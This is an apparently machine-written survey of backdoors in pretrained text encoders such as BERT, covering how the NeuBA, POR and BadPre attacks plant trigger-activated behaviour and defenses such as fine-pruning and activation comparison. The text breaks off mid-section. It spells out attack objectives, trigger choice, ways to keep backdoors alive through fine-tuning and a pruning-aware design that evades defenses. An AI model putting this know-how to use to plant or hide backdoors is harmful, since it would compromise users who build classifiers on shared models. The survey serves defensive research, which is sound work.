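# Locating and pruning backdoor neurons in pretrained transformer encoders

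## Pretrained text encoders and the backdoors planted in them

A pretrained text encoder is a neural network that turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers that a second, much smaller network can use to classify the text. Training an encoder from scratch takes billions of words and a lot of computing, so most people download one from a public repository such as Hugging Face and adapt it to their own task (the downstream task), for instance separating spam from ordinary email. A malicious publisher can train a hidden rule, known as a backdoor, into the encoder. The encoder works as expected on ordinary text, but when a particular word or symbol (the trigger) appears, its output changes in a way the publisher has arranged. Classifiers that users later build on the encoder inherit the backdoor. Researchers call a backdoor task-agnostic if the attacker can plant it without knowing the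 downstream task.

One family of defenses searches the encoder for neurons that respond to the trigger and deletes them. Judging these defenses requires knowing what a neuron is in this kind of network and what the attacker has trained the network to do.

### From pretraining to a classifier

The standard example is BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which most of the attacks and defenses in this field use as their test case. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes training the network in two stages. The first, pretraining, uses unlabeled text, with 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion from English Wikipedia. In a task called masked language modeling, the procedure picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, replaces most of them with a mask symbol, and adjusts the network to predict the original tokens from the words on both sides. The network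 is also trained to predict whether one passage followed another in the original text.

The second stage is fine-tuning. The user adds a small classification layer on top of the encoder and trains the two together on labeled examples of the downstream task. BERT places a classification token, CLS, in front of every text, and the encoder's final vector at that position serves as a summary of the whole text. The classification layer takes only this vector as input. In BERT-base, the smaller of the two published versions, the CLS vector has 768 entries, so a task with K classes adds K × 768 weights. Spam detection has two classes, so it adds 1,536 weights to an encoder with 110 million parameters.

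Fine-tuning may change all 110 million parameters, but it is brief. Devlin and colleagues made three passes over the training data for each task in GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks, and estimated that replicating all the results in their paper would take a few hours on a graphics processor.

The CLS vector is the obvious target for an attacker. It is the classification layer's only input from the text, so controlling it is enough to control the prediction.

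### Inside one layer

BERT-base is a stack of 12 layers of the same design, the transformer. Throughout the stack the network keeps one vector of 768 numbers for each token, and every layer updates these vectors in two steps. The first is attention: for each token the layer computes how much weight to give every other token, and mixes in information from them accordingly. Attention is the only route by which information moves between positions, so a trigger in the middle of a sentence can reach the CLS position only through it. The second step is the feed-forward block, which processes each position's vector separately from the others:

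FFN(x) = W2·GELU(W1·x + b1) + b2

Here x is the 768-number vector at one position. The matrix W1 expands it to 3,072 numbers, and W2 reduces it back to 768 after GELU is applied. GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones to near zero. The vectors b1 and b2 are learned offsets, or biases. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the inner width of transformers is typically four times the outer one.

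The same formula can also be written as a sum. Let w_i be the i-th row of W1, b1_i its bias and u_i the i-th column of W2. Then

FFN(x) = b2 + Σ_i h_i(x)·u_i, where h_i(x) = GELU(w_i·x + b1_i)

Each term of the sum is one feed-forward neuron, made up of one row of W1, its bias, and the matching column of W2. The neuron's activation is h_i(x). BERT-base has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 neurons of this kind. Each has 768 + 1 + 768 = 1,537 parameters, for a total of about 56.7 million, or slightly more than half of the encoder. Deleting a neuron means fixing its activation at zero, which removes its term from the sum and leaves the other terms in that block unchanged.

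*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) interprets each neuron as a key and a value. The key, row w_i, matches some pattern in the input, and the block adds the value, column u_i, to the output in proportion to the match. On this reading, a single neuron could act as a backdoor if its key matched the trigger and its value pushed the vector towards where the attacker wants it. Whether real backdoors are this compact is a disputed empirical question.

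### Three ways to plant the backdoor

Earlier attacks on pretrained encoders needed some knowledge of the downstream task, such as a labeled dataset resembling the victim's. Three attacks from 2021 dropped that requirement. Two of them, NeuBA and POR, fit an objective that Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Patronus*, a paper on defenses, write in one line:

minimize over θ: Σ L_E(M(x ⊕ t_i; θ), v_i) + Σ L_U(M(x; θ))

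M is the encoder, θ denotes its parameters, x is a clean text, and x ⊕ t_i is the same text with the i-th trigger inserted. The target vector v_i is a fixed output that the attacker chooses for that trigger. The first sum measures how far the encoder's outputs for triggered texts are from their target vectors. The second measures damage to the encoder's normal behavior. Without it, the attack would ruin the encoder, which would reveal the attack.

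*Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) introduced NeuBA, short for "neuron-level backdoor attack". Its training loss is L = L_BD + L_PT, where L_BD is the backdoor term and L_PT is the ordinary pretraining loss on clean text. For L_BD, the attacker inserts one of six rare mathematical symbols (≈, ≡, ∈, ⊆, ⊕, ⊗) into a text from a corpus of books and trains the encoder to output that symbol's target vector, whatever the rest of the text contains. The "neurons" in the name are the entries of this output vector, and the attack does not select any feed-forward neurons to carry the backdoor. After fine-tuning on SST-2, a set of movie-review sentences with positive or negative labels, the backdoored encoder had a clean accuracy of 93.2%, against 93.6% for a clean BERT. With the best triggers inserted, the classifier labelled 100.0% of the negative sentences positive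 and 93.0% of the positive ones negative, on average over five fine-tuning runs.

Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, protect normal behavior differently. Their attack, POR (for "predefined output representation"), starts from two copies of a clean BERT. One copy stays frozen as a reference and the other receives the backdoor. Write T_i for the output vector at token i in the copy under attack, T_i′ for the same vector in the reference copy, and MSE for the mean squared difference between two vectors. The losses are then

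- for a clean text: Σ_i MSE(T_i, T_i′), over all tokens;
- for a triggered text: MSE(T_CLS, v_t) + Σ_i MSE(T_i, T_i′), with the sum over all tokens except CLS.

The CLS vector of a triggered text moves to the target v_t, while all other outputs stay close to the original model's. The attack requires no masked-word training, and Shen and colleagues used only 280,000 text samples: 20,000 for each of nine triggers and 100,000 clean ones. They uploaded a backdoored model to Hugging Face and reported it, and the company confirmed that the threat was real.

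Cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, shows how thoroughly such training overrides the text. Zhao and colleagues compared the output vectors of texts with and without a trigger. The similarity was 0.97 in a clean BERT, as one would expect from adding a single odd word, but only 0.08 in a backdoored one. The backdoored model's vectors for different triggered texts had a similarity of 0.99, so they retained almost nothing of what distinguished those texts.

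In *BadPre*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021) corrupt the masked-word prediction task used in pretraining. They insert a rare token such as "cf" or "mn" into a share of the training texts, replace the correct answers for those texts with random words, and continue pretraining on a mix of clean and corrupted texts. The encoder learns to produce wrong representations whenever the trigger is present, but the attack sets no target vector for them. When Chen and colleagues used antonyms instead of random words as the false answers, the backdoor barely carried over to downstream tasks. They suspect this is because a word and its antonym fit the same contexts.

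BadPre's stated aim is to cause wrong answers of any kind. On SST-2, triggers lowered accuracy to 51.26%, while a classifier built on a clean encoder scored 92.20% on the same triggered sentences. In *UOR* (2023), a later attack paper, Du, Li and colleagues distinguish such disruption from a backdoor attack proper, which should activate a particular label. The published results suggest that the difference is small in practice. On MRPC, a paraphrase recognition task, Chen and colleagues report an F1 score of zero and an accuracy of 31.62% for triggered inputs. The classifier therefore recognized no true paraphrases, and all its correct answers were on pairs that are not paraphrases, as would be expected if it gave every triggered input the same answer. In *Removing Backdoors in Pre-trained Models by Regularized Continual Pre-training* (2023), Zhu, Cui and colleagues confirmed in their own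 tests that BadPre can steer a classifier to a certain label, and they measure it in the same way as the other two attacks.

Backdoors can also be planted in encoders newer than BERT's generation. Zhao and colleagues planted a POR backdoor in bge-large-en-v1.5, a model for producing text vectors, and the trigger succeeded on every SST-2 input they tested.

### Why the backdoor survives fine-tuning

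A backdoor can survive fine-tuning even though fine-tuning can change every parameter. The usual explanation is that the triggers are rare. Fine-tuning changes the network only in response to the user's own texts, and if none of these contains the trigger, training never penalizes the network's response to it.

In the feed-forward formula, the training correction to a neuron's column u_i is proportional to its activation h_i(x). The correction to its row w_i is proportional to the slope of GELU at the neuron's input, which is close to zero when that input is strongly negative. A neuron that stays inactive on all of the user's texts therefore hardly changes. If the backdoor sits in such neurons, fine-tuning will leave it mostly intact, although the backdoor may also depend on other parts of the network that do change.

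Zhang and colleagues tested how a trigger's rarity affects the backdoor. They sorted tokens into four levels by distance from the fine-tuning data. Level 1 tokens occur in the data, level 2 tokens are among the 500 nearest neighbors of a level 1 token by input embedding (the vector with which a token enters the network), and levels 3 and 4 are farther away. They used six random tokens from each level as triggers. Level 1 triggers did far worse than the rest, succeeding less than 20% of the time on the Enron spam dataset. Success rates rose and became more uniform as distance increased. Higher learning rates in fine-tuning also weakened the backdoor considerably, though large ones could hurt accuracy on clean text.

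Rarity probably isn't the only thing that determines whether a trigger survives fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues also expected fine-tuning to erase common words more easily than rare ones, but report that this did not hold for their attack. They also found that survival varies a good deal between triggers. In their test of the NeuBA encoder that its creators had released, ≡ worked 98.7% of the time and ⊕ only 6.5%. Text length matters too, because a single trigger in a long text may not be enough to flip the prediction.

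### Why the attacker cannot choose the label in advance

The attacker fixes the target vector v_t, but the user's fine-tuning determines which label that vector produces. If the classification layer has a weight vector c_k and a bias β_k for each class k, a triggered text receives the class with the largest score c_k·v_t + β_k. The c_k do not exist yet at the time of the attack, because they are later initialized randomly on the user's machine and trained on the user's data. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the same backdoored BERT with several random seeds, the same trigger produced different labels from run to run, in most cases with a success rate near 100% for that run's label.

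An attacker who can query the finished classifier can find out which label the trigger produces. Zhang and colleagues feed it the trigger alone and record the predicted label. Du and colleagues found this unreliable, since the trigger alone sometimes lands in a different region of the output space than a text containing it. They instead insert the trigger into many task texts and take the most frequent prediction.

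All the triggers might still lead to the same label, which would be useless to an attacker who wants a different one. The attacker can reduce this risk by planting several triggers whose target vectors are far apart. Shen and colleagues build their target vectors entirely from the values +1 and −1. Opposite vectors are useful, as the two-class case shows. The label depends on the sign of d·v + β, where v is the target vector, d is the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, and β is the difference between their biases. Replacing v with −v flips the sign of d·v but leaves β unchanged, so the two triggers yield different labels whenever |d·v| exceeds |β|.

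With more classes, the attacker has to spread the vectors more widely. Shen and colleagues tried two schemes on AG News, a news-topic task with four classes. Nine vectors that change step by step from all −1 to all +1 reached 75% of the labels on average. Eight vectors covering every sign combination of three equal blocks reached 95%. On a task with nine classes, the second scheme reached 67.8%, and 82% with twice as many triggers. Du and colleagues instead learn the target vectors during training. Their loss groups texts by trigger, pulls the vectors within each group together and pushes the groups apart, which spreads the vectors over the output space.

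### Measuring attack and damage

The basic measure is the attack success rate, ASR. Zhu and colleagues define it for a trigger t and a class C. They insert t into every test text whose true class is not C, and compute

ASR(t, C) = (number of these texts that the classifier assigns to C) / (number of these texts)

A trigger's attack success rate (ASR) is taken as its highest rate over all classes, since the attacker can learn which label the trigger produces. Average ASR is the mean over the attacker's triggers, and maximum ASR is the rate for the most successful one. The two can differ widely. For the NeuBA encoder fine-tuned on a hate-speech dataset, Zhu and colleagues measured an average of 83.43% and a maximum of 100%. An attacker can use the best trigger every time, so a defense has to lower the maximum, which can stay at 100% even when the average is low.

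Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test texts that the classifier labels correctly. It is used to measure how much the backdoor, and later the defense, reduces the classifier's accuracy in ordinary use.

No defense can be expected to bring ASR to zero. A classifier with no backdoor also makes mistakes, and some of them happen to fall on the class in question. Zhao and colleagues measured this floor by running the same test on clean BERT models:

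| Dataset | Clean accuracy, clean model | ASR, clean model | ASR, NeuBA | ASR, POR (first scheme) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (short movie-review sentences) | 92.66% | 8.02% | 75.92% | 100.00% |
| IMDB (full movie reviews) | 93.00% | 9.25% | 11.15% | 99.53% |
| OLID (offensive tweets) | 84.07% | 30.90% | 87.89% | 100.00% |
| Enron (spam) | 99.10% | 0.39% | 31.46% | 58.55% |

The floor on OLID is almost twice the overall error rate because the classes are unequal in size and one of them is misclassified more often. An ASR of 31% after a defense therefore means that the attack is gone on OLID, but on Enron it means the attack is still as strong as NeuBA was with no defense. On IMDB, NeuBA had hardly any effect to begin with, so a defense that lowers its ASR to 9% has achieved almost nothing.

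Figures for the same attack also vary between papers. On SST-2, Zhu and colleagues report an average ASR of 100% for NeuBA, while Zhao and colleagues report 75.92%. The two groups used different backdoored encoders, and the result can also depend on how triggers are inserted and how labels are assigned to them. It is therefore safest to compare defenses using figures from the same paper.

### Two kinds of defender

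Defenders act at different stages and have different data. The first is the platform that hosts the encoder and wants to clean it before anyone downloads it, which is the setting Zhu and colleagues study. The platform does not know the downstream task and has only unlabeled general text, which in their main experiments is 20,000 samples from a corpus of books. A single cleaning has to protect every classifier later built on the encoder. The platform also cannot tell whether a given encoder contains a backdoor, so the treatment must do little harm to clean encoders.

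The second is the user, who has already fine-tuned the encoder and holds clean data from the task. Zhang and colleagues tested their defenses in this setting, including fine-pruning, which deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs and then fine-tunes what remains. The user's job is easier than the platform's. The user can probably delete a neuron that stays inactive on their own emails without harming the spam filter, even if another task would need that neuron. The user can also check clean accuracy on the actual task after each round of deletions, whereas the platform can only guess at the effect on tasks it has never seen.

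A platform or user trying to remove a backdoor doesn't know the trigger, so they have no triggered texts to test with and must decide which neurons to delete, and how many, from clean text alone. Researchers can report the attack success rate (ASR) because they planted the backdoor themselves.

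## Fine-pruning in its original form

Fine-pruning was developed in work on images and speech, three years before the attacks on BERT. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) consider a user who pays someone else to train a classifier and receives a network that may contain a backdoor. The user has clean, labeled examples of the task but does not know the trigger.

### Backdoors and spare capacity

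Liu and colleagues start from the idea that a network must have spare capacity if it can learn a backdoor and still do its real task well. The backdoor may then sit in neurons that the real task hardly uses. Their evidence came from *BadNets* (2017), an early study of a backdoored traffic-sign detector. The backdoor was planted by adding mislabeled pictures of signs with a sticker on them to the training data. The detector was a convolutional network, in which each layer slides many small filters over the image. Each filter produces a channel, which is a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. *BadNets* compared the average activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer on images with and without the sticker. Three groups of channels responded only when the sticker was present, and the sticker had no effect on the others.

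A second experiment suggests that these channels cause the misbehavior. The experimenters kept the convolutional layers and retrained the rest of the network on Swedish traffic signs, as a user might. The same channels still responded to the trigger, and accuracy was 61.6% on triggered images and 74.9% on clean ones. Multiplying the channels' input weights by 20 lowered accuracy to 45.1% on triggered images and 68.3% on clean ones. The drop was larger on triggered images, but the drop on clean images suggests that the channels were not wholly separate from the normal task.

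*BadNets* ends by suggesting that defenders find and inspect the parts of a network that clean validation data never activates. Liu and colleagues also found such parts in a face recognition network and a speech recognition network, and deleted them rather than inspecting them.

### The procedure

The networks in these tests use ReLU, an activation function that outputs zero for any negative input and leaves positive inputs unchanged. A neuron is dormant on an input if its output is exactly zero. In a convolutional layer, a "neuron" here means a whole channel. The defense has four steps:

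1. Run N clean inputs x_1, …, x_N through the network and compute each neuron's average activation, ā_i = (1/N) Σ_n a_i(x_n).
2. Delete the neuron with the lowest average and measure accuracy on clean data again.
3. Continue in increasing order of ā_i until accuracy has dropped by more than a preset limit.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean, labeled data with a small learning rate.

The first three steps only require running the network. Fine-tuning takes more computing, but it finished within an hour on AlexNet, the speech network, whereas training AlexNet from scratch can take more than six days. Liu and colleagues prune only the last convolutional layer because pruning there affects the network's behavior more than pruning earlier layers.

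The recipe is still used as a baseline. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applies it with performance loss limited to 2.5%.

### Three phases of pruning

Liu and colleagues tested the defense on three backdoors. In the first, a face recognition network identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. In the second, a network for spoken digits labeled each digit as the next one up when the recording contained a certain noise. The third was the traffic-sign backdoor, which was meant to make the network assign any wrong class to a sign with a Post-it note on it.

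For faces and speech, the success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's label. For traffic signs it is 1 − A_trigger/A_clean, where A_trigger and A_clean are the accuracies on triggered and clean images. A rate of 35% means that the trigger lowers the detector's accuracy by about a third.

Pruning affects clean accuracy and attack success in roughly three phases. The first neurons removed are ones that neither clean nor triggered inputs activate, so both measures stay flat. The next neurons respond to the trigger but not to clean inputs, so attack success drops sharply while accuracy holds. Finally, pruning reaches neurons needed for clean inputs, and it stops when accuracy falls.

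The first phase is long, with attack success dropping only after pruning had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's channels. In a layer of 256 channels, the size in the speech and traffic-sign networks, that would be 174 to 210 channels. Pruning half of them would have barely reduced attack success. The defender also can't observe the drop without the trigger, and clean accuracy is about the same before and after it. The only visible signal is the loss of accuracy in the third phase, so the defender has to keep pruning until clean accuracy starts to fall.

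When that damage was limited to 4%, pruning alone lowered the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

The order of the phases also suggests that the backdoor neurons were at least slightly active on clean data. If their average activations had been exactly zero, the ranking could not have separated them from neurons that never fire, and attack success would probably have declined gradually from the start.

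Later tests often prune a fixed share of neurons instead of using the stopping rule. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, pruned 20% and then fine-tuned for 50 passes over the clean data. On ResNet-18, a common image network, the average success rate over six attacks was still 19.6% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), 65.4% on GTSRB (traffic signs) and 33.4% on TinyImageNet (200 classes). A simple patch trigger still worked at least 99.9% of the time on all three. If the 2018 curves apply here, 20% is well inside the first phase, so these results may reflect the fine-tuning more than the pruning.

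### Why fine-tuning alone often fails

The last step, fine-tuning on clean data, weakened the speech backdoor on its own, but pruning first weakened it much further. Attack success was 77% with no defense, 43.5% after fine-tuning alone and 2% after fine-pruning.

Liu and colleagues explain the difference by noting that a ReLU neuron that is dormant on every clean input receives no gradient, so fine-tuning leaves its weights exactly as the attacker set them. The same mechanism helps a rare trigger in BERT survive fine-tuning, although there the updates do not vanish entirely. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024), a study of pruning for efficiency, notes that inactive neurons receive zero or very small gradients under many modern activation functions.

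This can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning alone also reduced the face backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0%, even though that network had clearly visible backdoor neurons. Fine-tuning may have worked there because these neurons fired weakly on some clean inputs, or because it changed the earlier layers so that the trigger no longer activated those neurons.

In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) reported evidence for a different cause. They fine-tuned an image classifier whose trigger was a faint second picture blended into the image. After 100 passes over 5% of the clean training data, attack success had fallen only from 97.7% to 82.2%. They then measured the gradients of all 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer. All the gradients were tiny, and they were about as small for ordinary neurons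 as for those that react most to the trigger. The researchers attribute this to the network already fitting the clean data, which leaves few errors for fine-tuning to correct.

*BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defenses, reports a result that fits this account. Fine-tuning changed one backdoored network very little when it already classified 99% of the fine-tuning data correctly, and much more when additional poisoned training data had lowered that accuracy to 92%. If this is right, pruning may also help by lowering accuracy, which would make fine-tuning change the network more.

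Pruning before fine-tuning doesn't always improve the result. Over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, Zhu, Wei and colleagues found that the average attack success rate was 38.8% after fine-tuning alone and 21.7% after fine-pruning. But for one attack that poisons only correctly labeled images, the success rate was 10.8% after fine-tuning alone and 78.7% after fine-pruning.

### When clean and triggered inputs use the same neurons

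Liu and colleagues also found a counterexample to their own premise by considering an attacker who expects pruning. An attacker who controls training can make the network process clean and triggered inputs with the same small set of neurons, while the rest stay dormant on both. In the face network, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer were dormant on all inputs. The dormant neurons act as decoys, because a defender who prunes from the bottom of the ranking removes them first and leaves the backdoor intact.

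Pruning alone then fails. For face recognition, attack success fell only after clean accuracy had dropped below 23%. For speech recognition, reducing attack success to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the original attack. For traffic signs, attack success remained high even as pruning reduced clean accuracy.

Fine-tuning, on the other hand, now has something to work on. Clean inputs activate the neurons that carry the backdoor, so training on clean data changes their weights. The success rates after each defense were:

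| Backdoor | Attack | No defense | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | original | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | original | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech | pruning-aware | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | original | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points in these tests and raised it for traffic signs. Liu and colleagues write that fine-tuning alone and fine-pruning work equally well against the pruning-aware attack. This is true for faces and roughly true for traffic signs, but for speech the attack still succeeded 52% of the time after fine-tuning alone and 0% after fine-pruning. If pruning had removed only decoy neurons, it should have made no difference for speech. It may also have removed some of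 the shared neurons before reaching its limit, though the paper does not examine this.

The counterexample shows that a backdoor does not need dormant neurons. Liu and colleagues suggest that the trigger could instead suppress neurons that clean inputs activate, or that the backdoor could depend on how strongly a neuron fires rather than whether it fires. Ranking neurons by their average activation on clean inputs would detect neither kind of backdoor. Liu and colleagues also do not guarantee that fine-tuning removes the backdoor, since the attacker chooses the starting weights and might find ones that let it survive.

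A backdoor can also share neurons with clean behavior when the attacker makes no attempt to evade pruning. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) studies spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in discrete pulses, and an attack that alters only training examples and keeps their correct labels. Pruning the least active neurons up to a 4-point loss of accuracy did not reliably weaken the backdoor, which the paper attributes to the network having learned the trigger with neurons it also uses for clean data. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests pruning on object detectors, which are closer to the traffic-sign case. Attack success fell below 50% for three detectors once the pruning threshold passed 50% to 70%, but by then the detectors had largely stopped working. *ToxScreen* (2026) found mixed results for language models, where pruning removed one backdoor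 before it damaged general ability, but another persisted as the model degraded.

### What changes in a text encoder

Liu and colleagues tested only convolutional networks with ReLU activations, and they say they can't be sure the defense applies to other designs, such as the recurrent networks then common in language processing. A transformer encoder differs from the networks they tested in several ways.

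BERT uses GELU, which makes "lowest average activation" ambiguous. With ReLU, the lowest possible output is zero, so the neurons with the lowest averages are also the least active. GELU's output falls to about −0.17 for inputs near −0.75 and returns almost to zero for strongly negative inputs. A neuron whose inputs stay near −0.75 therefore ranks below one whose output stays near zero. Adapting the method requires deciding whether to rank neurons by the signed average or by the magnitude of the activation.

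Pruning only the last layer is also harder to justify. The last block holds only a twelfth of BERT-base's feed-forward neurons, and BERT adds each block's output to the vector that entered the block. If earlier layers have moved the CLS vector towards the attacker's target, that shift can pass through the last block even if a defender deletes all of that block's neurons. Anyone adapting fine-pruning to transformers therefore has to choose which layers to prune.

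The other two assumptions, a known task and labeled data, still hold for a user who has already fine-tuned the encoder, but not for a platform that hosts it. The platform could use masked-word prediction, which needs only plain text, to decide when to stop pruning and to do the final fine-tuning. However, a small loss on masked-word prediction does not guarantee a small loss on every downstream task.

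## Finding the neurons that a trigger activates

Fine-pruning ranks neurons by their activity on clean data because the defender has only clean data. A researcher who knows the trigger can look for backdoor neurons more directly by running the encoder on the same texts with and without the trigger and comparing each neuron's activations. Much of the evidence that text encoders contain such neurons comes from this comparison.

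### Comparing activations with and without the trigger

The procedure has four steps:

1. Take N clean texts x_1, …, x_N and make a second copy of each with the trigger t inserted, x_n ⊕ t.
2. Run both copies through the encoder and record the activation h_i of every feed-forward neuron at a chosen token, usually CLS.
3. Reduce each neuron's 2N values to one number that measures its response to the trigger.
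4. Sort the neurons by that number.

Researchers run each text with and without the trigger because two unrelated sets of texts would also differ in topic, length and wording, and neurons sensitive to those differences would seem to respond to the trigger. They still need a control, since any odd word changes a sentence a little. *UNIT* (2024), a study of image classifiers, compares the activations of selected neurons on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images, both in backdoored models and in a clean model, for which the trigger has no special meaning. Clean and triggered images gave indistinguishable activations in the clean model and very different ones in the backdoored models.

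Another control keeps the backdoored model and changes the trigger. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines text generators that switch from English to French or German after a three-word Latin phrase, and compares that phrase with ten fake Latin phrases per language. This control can distinguish a response to the trigger from a response to any strange phrase.

For step 3 a researcher can choose among three statistics:

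- **Mean difference:** d_i = (1/N) Σ_n [h_i(x_n ⊕ t) − h_i(x_n)].
- **Standardized difference:** z_i = d_i / s_i, where s_i is the standard deviation of h_i over the clean texts.
- **Active or inactive:** a neuron counts as active when h_i > 0, and as trigger-only when it is active on triggered text but not on clean text. GELU preserves the sign of its input, so a neuron is active exactly when w_i·x + b1_i is positive.

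Four invented neurons, each measured on four pairs of texts, show how far these statistics can disagree:

| Neuron | Clean texts | Same texts with trigger | d_i | s_i | z_i | Trigger-only? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05, −0.03, −0.04, −0.04 | 0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.007 | 147 | yes |
| 2 | 0.2, 1.8, 0.4, 1.6 | 1.4, 3.0, 1.6, 2.8 | 1.20 | 0.71 | 1.7 | no |
| 3 | −0.02, −0.01, −0.02, −0.01 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 6 | yes |
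| 4 | 0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | −1.10 | 0.07 | −16 | no |

The mean difference ranks neuron 2 first, although its activation varies almost as much between clean texts as it does in response to the trigger. The standardized difference ranks neuron 1 first, but it also places neuron 3 above neuron 2, because a neuron that barely varies on clean text has a tiny s_i, and dividing by it turns even a small change into a large score. Adding a small constant to s_i or requiring a minimum d_i reduces this problem. The active-or-inactive test gives neurons 1 and 3 the same score and misses neuron 4, which the trigger switches off.

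None of the three statistics accounts for how a neuron's activation affects the block's output. A change of d_i in the activation adds d_i·u_i to that output, so a neuron whose column u_i has a small norm can respond strongly to the trigger and still have little effect.

### Neurons active only on triggered text

Zhu and colleagues used the active-or-inactive test in a pilot experiment on BERT. Earlier work had found that pretrained models activate different groups of neurons for different tasks. A backdoor is unrelated to the original pretraining task, so they expected triggered texts to activate a separate group of neurons.

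They recorded all the feed-forward neurons in BERT's 12 layers at the first token, CLS, and computed an overlap ratio:

overlap ratio = (neurons active on both clean and triggered text) / (neurons active on triggered text)

In the invented example, neurons 1, 2 and 3 are active when the trigger is present, but only neuron 2 is also active on clean text, so the ratio is 1/3. Neuron 4 is not counted. If the trigger barely affects an encoder, the ratio should be close to 1.

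The experiment covered POR and NeuBA encoders and texts from three datasets: SST-2, HSOL (hate speech) and AG News. The ratio was high in clean BERT and low in the backdoored encoders. Zhu and colleagues also counted the trigger-only neurons, shown here with their share of BERT-base's 36,864 feed-forward neurons:

| Encoder | SST-2 | HSOL | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| POR | 1,455 (3.9%) | 1,209 (3.3%) | 1,522 (4.1%) |
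| NeuBA | 2,065 (5.6%) | 1,555 (4.2%) | 1,633 (4.4%) |

These counts fell after the researchers repaired the encoders, which fits the idea that the neurons have something to do with the backdoor.

The figures are hard to interpret because Zhu and colleagues do not state how they combine many texts into one count. A neuron might count as active on clean data if it fires on at least one clean text, if its average activation is above zero, or if it fires on most clean texts. A trigger-only neuron would have to be silent on every clean text under the first rule, but under the second it could fire on a fair number of them, as long as its average activation was not above zero. They might also have counted the neurons separately for each text and averaged the counts.

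The overlap ratio also depends on the rule. If the ratio and the count use the same rule, the ratio equals 1 minus the number of trigger-only neurons divided by the number active on triggered text. With 1,455 trigger-only neurons, the ratio would be 0.52 if triggered texts activated 3,000 neurons and 0.85 if they activated 10,000. A low ratio therefore reflects both how few neurons are active overall and how many the trigger adds.

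Comparing datasets is also complicated because the triggers differed. For POR the trigger was "cf" on SST-2 and HSOL but "mn" on AG News, and for NeuBA it was ≈ on SST-2 and ≡ on the other two. The high NeuBA count on SST-2 could therefore come from the symbol or from the texts. The count changed even when the trigger stayed the same, from 1,455 to 1,209 for "cf" and from 1,555 to 1,633 for ≡, so the surrounding text matters somewhat. Each encoder carries several triggers, and the experiment does not show whether they share neurons.

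Unlike the ratio, the counts also lack a control, because Zhu and colleagues give no trigger-only count for clean BERT. There, "cf" would presumably push some neurons across zero too. A threshold at zero counts a change as small as neuron 3's the same as a large one, so part of the 3% to 6% may be ordinary variation.

### Shifts in a block's output

*BadActs* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows full distributions of activations instead of counts. It plots two neurons in the eighth layer of a backdoored BERT, on clean and triggered SST-2 sentences. The trigger shifts the distribution of one neuron, while the other neuron's distribution is nearly the same on both sets of sentences.

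Yi and colleagues use "neuron" to mean one of a layer's 768 outputs, whereas Zhu and colleagues use it to mean one of the 3,072 hidden units inside the layer's feed-forward block. When the trigger appears, output j of the feed-forward block changes by Σ_i Δh_i·u_ij, where Δh_i is the change in hidden unit i and u_ij is the weight from that unit to output j. A large shift in one output can come from a single hidden unit or from small changes in hundreds of them, so we can't tell from the plot which hidden units to delete.

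The attack is also different, a task-specific one in the style of *BadNets*. The attacker inserts rare words such as "cf" into labeled SST-2 sentences and trains the model to give those sentences a chosen label. This links the trigger to a sentiment class from the start, whereas POR and NeuBA link it to a target vector, which may involve other neurons or larger changes. The plots are therefore only indirect evidence about POR and NeuBA.

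To measure the shifts, Yi and colleagues compute each output's mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i on clean validation texts. An output is normal for a given text if it lies between μ_i − 3σ_i and μ_i + 3σ_i, a band that covers 99.7% of values in a Gaussian distribution. The text's score is the share of outputs across all layers that are normal. BERT-base has 12 × 768 = 9,216 such outputs, so about 28 should fall outside their bands on an average clean text.

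The scores separate triggered text from clean text well. For the rare-word attack on SST-2, a randomly chosen triggered sentence scored lower than a randomly chosen clean one 98.8% of the time. The figure was 98.0% for whole-sentence triggers, 88.8% for sentence-structure triggers and 87.4% for writing-style triggers. The rare-word trigger probably moves many outputs at once, because averaging over every output would hide a shift in only two or three. The method doesn't require knowing the trigger in advance, but it does require triggered texts to arrive. Yi and colleagues use it in a defense that corrects activations while the model is running.

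### An entropy test from image classifiers

*Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to identify suspicious neurons in image classifiers without knowing which inputs carry the trigger. The method looks at a neuron's pre-activation, the value that enters the activation function. For a channel in a convolutional layer, it uses the largest pre-activation over the image.

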